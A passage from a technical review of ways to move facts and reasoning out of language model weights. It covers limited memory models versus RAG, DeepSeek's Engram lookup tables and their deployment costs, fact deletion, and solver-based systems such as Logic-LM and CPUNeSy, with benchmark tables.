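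Forcing a lookup before each answer recovers some of these missed facts. The largest gain was 9.3 percentage points, for the smaller model on T-REx. The web-trained model's score on SimpleQA Verified rose from 21.7 to 27.6 per cent. But forced lookups can also mislead the model. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, they corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.7 points. Forcing a lookup every time is therefore only a partial substitute for teaching the model when to look something up.

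### How it compares with RAG

RAG is simpler because it needs no retraining, so the case for limited memory models depends partly on whether they perform better. Zhao and colleagues found that neither method is always better. With RAG, a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights scored 37.5 per cent on PopQA and 75.8 on T-REx, while an LMLM of the same size scored 52.0 and 58.7. T-REx takes its statements word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia can often find the exact sentence the model has to complete.

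Feldman and colleagues got a similar result, and also tried combining the two methods:

| Model, 360 million weights, with web data | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

RAG did better on TriviaQA and T-REx, while Co-LMLM did better on the harder questions about obscure subjects. Combining them worked better than using either alone on all four tests. But a SmolLM2 model of the same size, trained on far more text, scored even higher on TriviaQA using only RAG, with 52.2 per cent.

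Both studies used a basic RAG system that searched by keywords and added four short passages to the prompt. The models had no special training in using these passages. A better search might narrow Co-LMLM's lead on obscure facts, but it would not give RAG the other advantage of limited memory models, which is that facts are easy to delete.

### From small models to large ones

The largest limited memory model that either group trained from scratch has 382 million weights, and the existing model adapted for the TOFU test has about 1 billion. The largest open model in Li's study of factual recall has 1.6 trillion. Nobody has yet shown the method works at anything like that scale. It might help large models less, because they already remember many of the facts that a small model has to look up. But the PopQA scores suggest that even a model with 8 billion weights lacks most long-tail facts.

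The experiments also leave out the later training that teaches commercial models to follow instructions and to reason through problems step by step. Zhao and colleagues expect the benefits of lookup to remain after instruction training, since that training mainly changes how a model responds, but they haven't tested this. They say their models are too small for a meaningful test of reasoning.

One of the main hopes for the method is that freeing weights from facts will improve a model's language and reasoning, but this has not yet been shown. The limited memory models scored about the same as their ordinary counterparts on the language-understanding tests, although these tests may be too crude to detect an improvement in models this small. So far, the measured gains are in factual accuracy and in predicting text that contains facts.

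## Can the fact memory be separated inside the network itself?

Limited memory language models keep facts as text that people can edit, but developers have to annotate the whole training corpus first, and the model has to search a store while it writes. Another design leaves the facts as trained numbers and stores them in tables with millions of rows. For each token, the model reads only a handful of rows, at addresses calculated from the text, so developers can add rows without increasing the computation per token. Ordinary next-token training fills the rows, so nobody has to annotate the facts.

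### How Engram looks things up

DeepSeek and Peking University published Engram, the best-known design of this kind, in January 2026. Cheng and colleagues explain the motivation for it using the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". An earlier study examined how a language model interprets the name, layer by layer, when it reaches the word "Wales". In the first two layers, the model identifies only the country. By the fifth, it identifies the title of a prince's wife, and it doesn't identify Diana until the sixth. The model uses six layers to reconstruct a fixed fact that a lookup could supply immediately.

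For each token, Engram works as follows:

1. It merges variants of the same token, such as "Apple" with and without a capital letter or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. A short run of tokens like this is an n-gram. At the end of "Alexander the Great", the n-grams are "the Great" and "Alexander the Great", if each word is one token.
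3. It applies hash functions, which are fixed arithmetic rules that turn any n-gram into a row number. There are eight for each length of n-gram, each with its own table, so the model reads 16 rows.
4. It joins these rows into one long vector, e.
5. It calculates a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the vector affects the rest of the computation.

The gate compares the fetched vector with the hidden state h at that layer, a list of d numbers:

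gate = σ( norm(h) · norm(K e) / √d )

added to the hidden state = gate · V e

K and V are trained matrices, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the fetched vector fits the context and the fraction is 3, the gate is 0.95. If the fraction is −3, the gate is 0.05 and the fetched vector has almost no effect. Engram needs a gate because two or three tokens give little information about the context. For example, "the Great" appears in both "Alexander the Great" and "the Great Lakes", and the two-token lookup returns the same rows for both. The original version also passed the result through a short filter over neighbouring positions, but the filter contributed little.

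The network has an Engram module at only one or two layers. In tests with a single module, placing it at the second layer worked best. By then the hidden state contains enough context for the gate to work, and the lookup still comes early enough to leave later layers less to do.

### Dividing a budget between experts and tables

In a mixture-of-experts model, many weights are idle for any given token. Cheng and colleagues studied how to divide these spare weights between experts and memory tables while keeping the model's total size and computation per token fixed. They trained models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion weights, each using about a tenth of its weights per token, and varied the share of spare weights moved from experts to tables.

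The models did best with 20 to 25 per cent of the spare weights in tables. At the larger size, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 and perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. With about 60 per cent in tables, the models did roughly as well as with none. Beyond that the loss rose, because a table can only return what it has stored and can't do the computation of the experts it replaces.

The gain is small enough for training settings to matter, and Cheng and colleagues used the same settings for every model they compared. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, found that using the same settings can exaggerate the benefit of the tables. Kocur tested Chorus, a related n-gram design, on models with 16 to 349 million weights. At 47 million weights, the tables' advantage shrank by about a third when each kind of model trained at its own best learning rate, which sets how far each training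 step moves the weights. Chorus adds tables to a model, while Engram replaces some experts with tables, so the correction for Engram could be larger or smaller.

### Better reasoning, but hardly better recall

Cheng and colleagues then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. The first two models in the table have the same total size, and all three use 3.8 billion weights per token.

| Test | Experts only, 26.7 billion weights | With Engram, 26.7 billion | With larger Engram tables, 39.5 billion |
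|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (quiz recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (contest problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, scores rose 5 points on the reasoning test, 2 on TriviaQA, and hardly at all on PopQA. If the tables mainly stored facts, the largest gains should have been on TriviaQA and PopQA, which test recall.

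Cheng and colleagues attribute this to lookups freeing layers for other work. When they compared activity inside the two equally sized models, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled layer 12 of the other. The Engram model also scored much higher at finding several items hidden in a long text (97.0 against 84.2), even at a stage of training when both models had the same loss. Lookups handle local word patterns, so the attention heads may have more capacity for distant parts of the text. The explanation is plausible, but similar activity in two networks is indirect evidence for it.

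Making the tables larger continues to help. Cheng and colleagues increased the number of memory slots in a model with 3 billion weights from 258,000 to 10 million, which added as many as 13 billion weights. The loss fell by about the same proportion each time the table grew by a given factor. The largest model in the comparison above also improved on most tests, though not on programming or MATH, perhaps because its tables needed more training.

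However, each table weight helps a model much less than an ordinary weight does. Kocur added enough tables to a 47-million-weight model to bring it to 1.07 billion weights, and it still predicted text less well than a plain model with 107 million. When the tables were about as large as the rest of the network, each added weight was equivalent to 0.14 to 0.31 ordinary weights, with the lowest figure for the largest model. The case for tables therefore depends on their weights taking very little computation to use.

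### Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek used the design in a commercial model in September 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion weights in its main network and 196 billion in two Engram modules. One module is near the start of the network and the other is about a third of the way through. Each module looks up the last two, three and four tokens, using eight hash functions for each length, which gives it 24 tables of about 16 million rows each. The developers removed the short filter and trained the model on 45 trillion tokens.

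The report compares the model, before any training as an assistant, with two predecessors:

| Model | Weights in the main network | SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 30.1 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 55.2 | 73.5 |

These figures don't isolate Engram's contribution, because the new model also has a larger main network than V4-Flash, different attention layers and better training data, and the report includes no version trained without the tables. As Li's results on model size would predict, V4.1-Flash matches a much larger model on exam questions, which test skill as well as knowledge, but falls well short of it on obscure facts. If 196 billion weights of memory had made up for the smaller network, the gap on obscure facts should have been narrower.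 The report does show that Engram trains stably at this scale and runs in a commercial service.

*Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026) describes a table similar to DeepSeek's, with 320 million rows, in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

### Keeping the tables off the accelerator

Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can compute them before the first layer runs and fetch the rows from the server's ordinary memory while the earlier layers run. A mixture-of-experts model can't select its weights this early, because the choice of expert depends on the hidden state when the computation reaches that layer. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion weights, held entirely in ordinary memory, to models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The models generated text 1.9 and 2.8 per cent more slowly, respectively.

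In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the tables take up 203 GB, about as much as the vectors in Co-LMLM's largest index. For each token, the model reads 48 rows of 264 bytes, or less than 13 KB. Huang and Liu measured how soon the rows have to arrive when a server handles 128 conversations at once. The first module needs its rows within about 0.3 milliseconds, and the second has about 9.3 milliseconds because more layers run before it. A read from disk takes 2 to 4 milliseconds, so the second module's table can sit on a disk with no measurable slowdown. The first module's table needs faster storage or a small cache of recently used rows. With both sets of tables on four disks and a cache of about 1 GB, memory use on the server fell from 212 to 34 GiB, and each token took at most 1.4 per cent longer on average.

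Several servers can also share one copy of the tables, since the model never writes to them while in use. In *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a table in a memory pool that several machines can read directly. The models ran about 1 per cent slower or less than with a table in the server's own memory. The team had no trained Engram model, so they added the lookups to ordinary Qwen models and discarded what the lookups returned. In that set-up, the Engram computation itself slowed the models by 7 to 8 per cent, more than Cheng and colleagues' figures suggest.

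Developers therefore save accelerator memory without compressing or dropping any facts, but as with an external store, the total number of bytes doesn't shrink.

### Does an n-gram table hold facts or phrases?

The best evidence that the tables hold facts comes from switching them off. When Cheng and colleagues did this, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its original scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29 per cent. It kept 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension tests, where the passage contains the answer. Chen and colleagues' experiment on a DeepSeek model, described earlier, had a similar result on PopQA.

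These experiments show where a trained model stored its facts, but not whether the tables let it store more of them. A network trained with tables from the start may use them for facts it would otherwise have learned without them. Kocur's results suggest that this happens. The models were trained on Polish texts printed before 1918 and then tested on 688 quiz questions.

| Weights in the main network | With tables | Same model, n-gram tables set to zero | Plain model trained without tables |
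|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 14.6% | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| 107 million | 21.1% | 4.5% | 16.1% |
| 204 million | 21.8% | 5.4% | 23.0% |
| 349 million | 24.0% | 6.7% | 23.3% |

At the largest size, setting the tables to zero cut the score by nearly three quarters, yet a plain model without tables did almost as well as the full one. The tables clearly helped only at 107 million weights. These models are tiny and were trained on little text, so larger ones may behave differently. But in Cheng and colleagues' own comparison, replacing some of the experts with tables also helped little, raising the PopQA score by only 0.2 points.

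The way Engram finds its rows also makes it closer to a dictionary of phrases, some of whose entries contain facts about the thing named, than to a database of facts. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the end of names such as "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way". A model that has just read "Uppsala University" can fetch whatever the table has for that name, perhaps including a hint of its founding year, 1477, and carry it forward until it has to produce a date. With "the university in the Danish capital", it fetches rows for "the Danish capital" and similar fragments. Those words don't lead to the rows for "University of Copenhagen", so the main network has to make the connection.

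Huang and Liu skipped rows that had not come up in about 75 million tokens of sample text. Such rows account for 7 to 11 per cent of lookups when the model works as an agent, and 14 to 23 per cent in chat. Skipping them made predictions very slightly better on agent text and slightly worse on chat, while dropping the same share of rows at random did more harm. This suggests that prediction depends mostly on the common rows. The test is weaker evidence about rare facts, because they affect too few tokens to show up in an average, and Huang and Liu didn't test recall.

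A model may also fail to use its tables at all. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two Metis models, built by one researcher, whose gates closed during training. Deleting 1.77 billion weights of n-gram memory from the larger one changed its loss by less than 0.001, so Vollmer released both without the tables. The models had mistakenly been trained with a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) from the one Vollmer had configured, which may have contributed. Even without such a mistake, next-token training moves knowledge into a separate memory only if doing so lowers the loss.

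### Other ways to set memory apart

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, begin with a finished language model and train a second network to imitate a search. They build a kNN-LM store from a large body of text and note which next tokens the search would suggest at each point. A network with 1 billion weights learns to produce the same suggestions from the language model's hidden state. In use, the system mixes the two predictions:

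P(next token) = λ · P(memory network) + (1 − λ) · P(language model)

The memory network takes up 4 GB and replaces a store that would need 40 TB for 5 billion tokens, though the saving is large only compared with kNN-LM, a very wasteful format. Adding the network to the model Mistral 7B raised scores on five question-answering tests by an average of 12.3 per cent of their original value. The system began its answers 2.5 times as fast as RAG. The language model keeps all its own facts, so this design adds knowledge without making the original model smaller. The memory network also uses all its weights for every token.

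Memory3, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores knowledge in a form closer to documents. The model reads a collection of reference texts in advance and saves part of its internal activity for each one. While writing, it retrieves the saved activity for relevant texts and attends to it as though it had just read them. This takes less computation than RAG, which must process the retrieved text each time. Yang and colleagues trained a 2.4-billion-weight model this way and reported better results than some much larger models.

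Pouransari and colleagues at Apple described hierarchical memories in 2025. They sort the training documents into clusters by topic, divide those into smaller clusters, and give each cluster its own block of weights. For a new text, the system picks the matching blocks and adds them to a small model. A model with 160 million weights, plus 18 million fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. This design suits phones, which could load the blocks for one topic and leave the rest in storage. The system chooses blocks by the topic of the whole text, so it doesn't depend on the last few words as Engram does.

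Ghosal and colleagues aimed instead to make memorised text removable. In their memorisation sinks method (2025), each training document has an identifier that switches on its own set of neurons, the sinks, whenever the document comes up again. These neurons tend to store the document's exact wording, while neurons shared by all documents store patterns common to many of them. Developers can then switch off the sinks to stop the model reciting memorised text while keeping most of its general ability. In 2026 the group followed this with work on natively unlearnable models, which are designed from the start so that developers can remove memorised content later.

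### Reading, correcting and deleting one fact

Feldman and colleagues are still right that nobody can read a founding date from an Engram table. People can at least find where to look, which they can't do with ordinary weights. The hash functions are fixed, so an engineer can calculate exactly which rows the model fetches after "Uppsala University". But those rows don't separate the university's founding year from its location or anything else the model associates with the name.

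Other phrases also use the same rows. After merging variants, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 99,092 distinct tokens, which can form 9.8 billion pairs. For each row in a table of 16 million, there are about 600 possible pairs and about 60 million possible sequences of three tokens. Most never occur in real text, but some do. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that when unrelated phrases share a row, its value can become a mixture of them. Using eight hash functions helps, because two phrases that share one row will almost certainly differ in the other seven.

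This protects the model in normal use but complicates deletion. An owner who set Uppsala's rows to zero would erase everything the tables hold under that name and affect other phrases that use any of those rows. Huang and Liu found that the eight rows for an n-gram contribute separately, so losing one changes the combined contribution for that length of n-gram by about 35 per cent. The deletion might not remove the date, which could also be in the main network or in the rows for another name, such as "Uppsala universitet". To correct the date instead, the owner would have to train new values and then test what else had changed. In a limited memory language model, the owner would edit the entries that state the date.

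The other designs differ in what an owner can remove. MLP Memory has no separate entries, so changing a fact requires further training. A hierarchical memory has one block for a whole topic, which is far too coarse for removing a single date. Memory3 comes closest to an external store, because each saved memory belongs to a known text that a person can read, replace or delete. However, the model may still have learned the same fact in its weights. Memorisation sinks work at the level of a document, which suits an owner who must remove a copyrighted article. They are less suited to removing single facts, because information that many documents share is stored in the shared neurons. If hundreds of documents give 1477 as Uppsala's founding year, switching off the neurons for one of them would probably not remove the date.

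## How can a separate component do the reasoning?

A language model still does the reasoning when its facts are stored elsewhere. For example, a limited memory language model can look up 1477 and 1479, but its network has to compare them. The strictest form of separation also gives the reasoning to a separate component, a solver. The language model translates the question into a formal query or program, the solver derives the answer by fixed rules, and the language model puts the answer into words.

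### A query about five employees

Suchanek and Holzenberger's white paper mentions a request for all employees who work in a city with no public transport. Suppose a company's store contains these records:

| Employee | City | Public transport in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Alder | Bus |
| Ben | Birch | Tram |
| Carla | Cedar | None |
| David | Dale | No record |
| Eva | Dale | No record |

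A language model that knows the names of the store's relations can translate the request into a rule:

answer(x) ← works_in(x, c) and not has_transport(c)

In words, x is an answer if x works in some city c that does not have public transport. The solver checks each employee in turn. It finds public transport for Alder and Birch, so it rejects Anna and Ben. It finds none for Cedar or Dale, so it returns Carla, David and Eva. The language model then writes a sentence with the three names.

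Whether David and Eva belong in the answer depends on what a missing record means. Under the closed-world assumption, which ordinary databases usually follow, anything the solver can't derive from the store counts as false. This suits an airline's timetable, where a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. Under the open-world assumption, a missing record means "unknown". The solver tries to prove that a city has public transport and also that it doesn't. If it can prove neither, the result is unknown.

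| Employee | If a missing record means "none" | If it means "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben | Not an answer | Not an answer |
| Carla | Answer | Answer |
| David, Eva | Answer | Unknown |

Under the open-world reading, the system doesn't tell David that Dale has no buses when nobody has checked. But this reading works only if someone records what a city lacks as well as what it has. If the store listed only existing bus and tram lines, with no entry of "None" for Cedar, the query would never return anyone. Designers can combine the open-world and closed-world readings by declaring the transport records complete for certain cities and treating missing records as false only there.

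The translation can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the model writes a rule for employees who don't work in any city with public transport. On this table, that rule returns the same three names as the correct one. It fails only for someone who works in two cities, such as Alder and Cedar, whom it wrongly leaves out. *LOGICPO* (2025) reports a similar problem with sentences of the form "either A or B". Models translated them with a logical "or", which also allows both to be true, and the solver still returned the expected answer.

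### MRKL's router and calculator

A company might want many such components, each for a different kind of question. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed connecting them through a router, a small neural network that decides which component should handle an input. MRKL stands for "Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language" and is pronounced "miracle". AI21 Labs built a version called Jurassic-X.

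The components, or modules, can be neural networks, such as a general language model and smaller specialised ones. They can also be conventional programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a connection to a database. One module's output can be the final answer or the input to another module. To find out how many years older Uppsala University is than the University of Copenhagen, a MRKL system could get both dates from a database and send them to a calculator. If no module suits a question, the router passes it to the general language model. Unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, developers choose each module's job. They can add a module by retraining only the router.

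Karpas and colleagues concentrate on the difficulty of turning ordinary language into the exact inputs that a conventional program needs. For example, it takes some knowledge of the world to see that "I dropped one ball" may call for a subtraction. In their test, a language model with 7 billion weights had to turn an arithmetic question into an expression, which a calculator then evaluated. All errors therefore came from giving the calculator the wrong numbers or operation.

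After training on 40 problems with single-digit numbers, the system answered every addition correctly for numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3, which had no calculator, scored 80 per cent on three-digit additions and 9 per cent on five-digit ones. Current models calculate far better than GPT-3 did, so the more lasting results are about where extraction failed:

- A system trained on numbers written as digits scored only 15.6 per cent on numbers written as words. Training on words carried over to digits almost perfectly, with 98.7 per cent.
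- A system trained on single operations could handle most expressions with two. But it scored 1 per cent on questions that asked for the sum of one number and the product of two others.

Karpas and colleagues conclude that developers have to train and test the extraction separately for each module. They leave how to choose the right module to a separate discussion, and they take no firm position on which kinds of reasoning should happen outside the neural network.

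### Translating into logic

A calculator needs only a few numbers and an operation. A logic problem may need a dozen premises, all in formulas that fit together. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, gave a language model instructions and a few examples of how to write such formulas. It would translate a sentence saying that a light bulb glows if it is in a complete circuit into

Complete(Circuit) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb)

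The formulas then went to one of four solvers, depending on the type of problem. When a translation didn't run, Logic-LM fell back on the language model's own step-by-step reasoning in text, known as chain of thought. The results with GPT-4 were:

| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
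| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

Logic-LM did better on four of the five tests, but the share of its translations that ran fell sharply on problems in natural English. Computer programs generated most of the problems in the first three tests. Experts wrote the problems in FOLIO, and AR-LSAT uses real questions from the American law school admission test. Only a third of the AR-LSAT translations ran, so most of Logic-LM's answers on that test came from the language model's own reasoning.

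Pan and colleagues also tried returning the solver's error messages to the model so that it could correct its formulas. These messages can reveal a missing bracket, but not a misunderstanding of the problem. On FOLIO, this raised the share of formulas that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy among those fell slightly, from 80.4 to 79.9 per cent.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a single theorem prover, which returned "True", "False" or "Uncertain". The researchers had the model translate each problem into logic ten times and chose the most common result. With GPT-4, this gave 98.3 per cent accuracy on ProofWriter, far higher than chain of thought. They also had the models write the formulas and then judge the conclusion themselves. This brought no benefit, so the improvement came from the prover rather than from writing the problem in logic.

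On FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 72.5 per cent with the prover and 75.3 per cent with chain of thought, a difference that could be due to chance, but the two methods led to different kinds of mistakes. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The prover couldn't conclude that Harry had gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry was a person. In another, the model combined "Nazi", "German" and "politician" into one symbol, so the prover couldn't conclude that the man was German.

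With chain of thought, the model sometimes called a statement false when the premises didn't settle it. When asked whether platypuses were reptiles, it wrote that the premises contained no evidence of this, then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". The prover gave fewer definite answers than chain of thought, but more of them were right.

### Translating into probabilistic programs

Logic can return "unknown" for whether Dale has public transport, but it can't estimate how likely that is. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed translating language into probabilistic programs instead. Such a program describes how a situation might have come about, including what is uncertain. A program about tug-of-war, for example, could give each player an unknown strength and make stronger teams more likely to win.

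The language model translates a report that one team beat another into a condition that the program must satisfy, and a question about the next match into a query. A separate inference procedure then weights possible team strengths by how well they fit the reported result and calculates the probability that each team will win. New sentences can also add to the program itself, for instance by introducing a new concept.

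Wong and colleagues illustrate the idea with examples about family trees, objects on a kitchen table and people with goals. They present it as a proposal with small demonstrations, so they report no accuracy figures to compare with Logic-LM's. The approach removes one restriction of logic but makes translation harder, because it requires sensible probabilities as well as correct facts.

### Which errors dominate?

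When a translate-and-solve system gives a wrong answer, either the translation was wrong or the solver was. Researchers can separate these errors by giving the solver inputs known to be correct. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CPUNeSy*, using a medical test with 1,100 questions. A language model extracted a patient's details from a clinical note, and one of 55 calculators then calculated the answer. Given the correct details, the calculators answered every question correctly. When a DeepSeek model extracted the details, the system answered 824 questions correctly and 88 incorrectly, and declined to answer 188. All 88 errors therefore came from the extraction.

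CPUNeSy, a system published in September 2026, uses only facts and simple "if these, then that" rules, so its solver is sure to finish. A prover for full first-order logic, the kind used in FOLIO, may search forever. In CPUNeSy, the language model proposes facts, a gate controls which of them enter the solver's store, and the solver derives the answer. In the full version, the model extracts the facts twice, and the system gives no answer if the results differ.

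One of its tests concerns Chinese contract law. A sample problem asks whether Zhou may claim damages after he and Chen sign a form agreeing to conclude a service contract within thirty days, but Chen refuses without cause at the deadline. The model extracts four facts: the document is a subscription form, it promises a future contract, its parties and subject are clear, and one party has refused to conclude the contract. The solver then applies three legal rules: the first three facts make the form a preliminary contract, the refusal breaches it, and the breach lets Zhou claim damages.

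In half of the 240 problems, one link in such a chain is missing, so the answer should be no.

| Method | All problems | Problems with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Chain of thought with the rules supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Solver, facts extracted once | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Full CPUNeSy | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Li and colleagues examined twelve failures of the other methods and found that each had skipped exactly one step, which a solver can't do. But part of the solver's advantage probably comes from how little the model had to translate, since the legal rules were already formalized and it only had to extract facts from a short story.

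In an earlier version of the test, the solver gave no wrong verdicts in 457 attempts where the extracted facts were all correct. In a test on chains of mathematical theorems, 15 of 301 verdicts were wrong despite correct inputs. Most of these errors seem to have occurred because the recorded links between theorems offered a way around the missing step, so the fault was probably in the data rather than the solver's deductions.

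Other papers also identify translation as the weak point. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translated computer-generated problems accurately but did much worse on FOLIO and AR-LSAT, where the logical structure is often implicit. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists typical errors, such as omitting a bracket, dropping "for all", inventing a premise, or writing *like* in one formula and *likes* in another, which a solver treats as unrelated symbols.

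### Catching bad translations

The simplest check is to translate twice and compare the results. This catches occasional slips, but not an error the model makes both times. On the contract-law problems, the full CPUNeSy system did better than ordinary methods with some language models. But with DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, whose two translations tended to contain the same mistakes, it scored 7.9 points lower than the best ordinary method.

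Li and colleagues also had a language model recheck each extracted fact against the source. On a set of questions about confidentiality agreements, two extractions by DeepSeek had led to the same wrong answer in 252 cases. Rechecking withheld 63 of these wrong answers, but also 51 correct ones. The researchers calculate that, ignoring the extra computation, rechecking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 1.8 times as bad as no answer.

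A stricter gate can stop the model from writing the conclusion among the premises, where the solver would then "prove" it. In CPUNeSy, the model may supply only the kinds of fact that a case file could contain, such as a refusal to sign. Only the solver can derive legal conclusions, such as a right to damages. When the researchers inserted forbidden conclusions into 120 problems, the gate rejected all of them. However, it can't detect false facts of a permitted kind.

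Contradictions can also reveal translation errors. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a language model translates a puzzle and a solver looks for a solution. If there is none, the solver finds a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that can't all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. The model compares these few statements with the original text and corrects its translation. But a mistranslation may not cause a contradiction, as with the wrong rule about the five employees.

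Even measuring the quality of a translation is difficult. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, note that common scores reward overlap in wording. A translation with "some" instead of "every" may differ from the correct one in a single symbol, yet can ruin every later deduction. Their method derives statements from the correct formula, some that a good translation must imply and others that it must not. A theorem prover then tests the translation on both. In a controlled experiment, the severity of the error explained 80 per cent of the variation in their score, compared with at most 17 per cent for earlier measures. The method can help developers compare translators, but it can't check the translation of a user's new question because it needs the correct formula.

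### Drexler's alternative to sentences and logic

Many of these failures happen because logic requires exact symbols. Natural language is more forgiving but ambiguous. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposed quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), a medium for machines that removes the need to choose between logic and natural language.

A QNR is a graph whose parts carry vectors. The vectors act as words, and the graph shows how they relate to each other, as grammar does in a sentence. Drexler argues that QNRs can express everything natural language can, and more. A vector can represent any word, as well as things that words describe poorly, such as an image. A graph can represent the structure of any sentence, as well as structures that no sentence has.

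A QNR can express information as loosely as a phrase or as strictly as a formula. Suppose the town of Dale has a bus on market days only. In logic, the designers have to decide whether that counts as public transport, or invent a new relation for it. In a QNR, a vector could represent "a bus on market days" next to an exact entry for the town's population. Systems would translate large amounts of text into this form, combine and correct the results, and reason over them without turning them back into sentences.

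Part of the reasoning would use approximate unification. A solver uses unification to match a rule to a fact, and normally the symbols must be identical. If the symbols were represented as vectors, a close match could be enough, so the solver could match *like* with *likes*. But a solver can guarantee that its conclusions follow from its facts and rules only when the matches are exact. If each step accepts an approximate match, the errors may add up over a long chain of steps and lead to a badly wrong conclusion.

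Drexler expected systems based on QNRs to be easier to interpret and more reliable than large language models, and to complement or replace them. His prospectus reports no experiments. He also wrote that there is no sharp line between QNRs and existing combinations of vectors and graphs, which makes the proposal hard to test as a whole.

### Compared with reasoning in text

A language model that writes out its own reasoning doesn't have to translate the problem into a program. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared this approach with using a solver on several kinds of problem, with GPT-4o in both cases. For the solver, the model wrote a program in Prolog or Python.

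| Type of problem | Chain of thought | Best result with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with one number hidden | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| School mathematics with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Easy zebra puzzles | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| Hard zebra puzzles | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| Conclusions from facts in ordinary English | 81.8% | 27.4% |

In a zebra puzzle, clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" determine who lives where and what they own. With six houses and six features, there are 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷, possible arrangements. A solver can try a value, follow its consequences and go back if they conflict with a clue. GPT-4o tended to work forward from the clues instead, which fails when no clue settles the next step. With a solver, CodeLlama, a much smaller model with 13 billion weights, averaged 35.2 per cent on these puzzles, compared with 28.2 per cent for GPT-4o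 without one.

The solver did worst on ordinary English, where conclusions depend on unstated rules. Its results on the puzzles also depended heavily on how the model wrote the programs. When the prompt included one example that translated a puzzle sentence by sentence, GPT-4o's average with Python rose from 38.1 to 71.7 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, before developers trained models to reason at length, so the gap on puzzles may be smaller for current models.

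The two approaches can also be combined by letting a model run programs while it reasons. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this with Python. They argue that it helps partly because programs can be much shorter than the equivalent reasoning in text. A program can check ten million numbers in a few dozen tokens, while a model that checks them in text has to write about each one. Some strategies that a text-only model could follow in principle would therefore never fit within its output limit.

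The test used 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4 per cent were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8 per cent only by the original Qwen3-8B without it. The model with Python had also received extra training, so Python may not account for the whole difference. On the problems that depended most on mathematical insight and least on calculation, the model with Python was still ahead by about 9 percentage points.

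In one geometry problem, the model derived an equation in text and then wrote a program to test which pairs of whole numbers allowed a solution. In another, it guessed a value from a simple case, tested the guess numerically, and then looked for a proof. Python carried out the calculations, but the language model chose what to calculate and interpreted the results. Adding Python therefore makes the system more capable but does not give it a separate reasoning component.

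### Proof checking in the mathematics of 2026

In the computer-checked mathematics of 2026, a neural network finds a proof and a separate program checks it. The best-known checker is Lean, a formal language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

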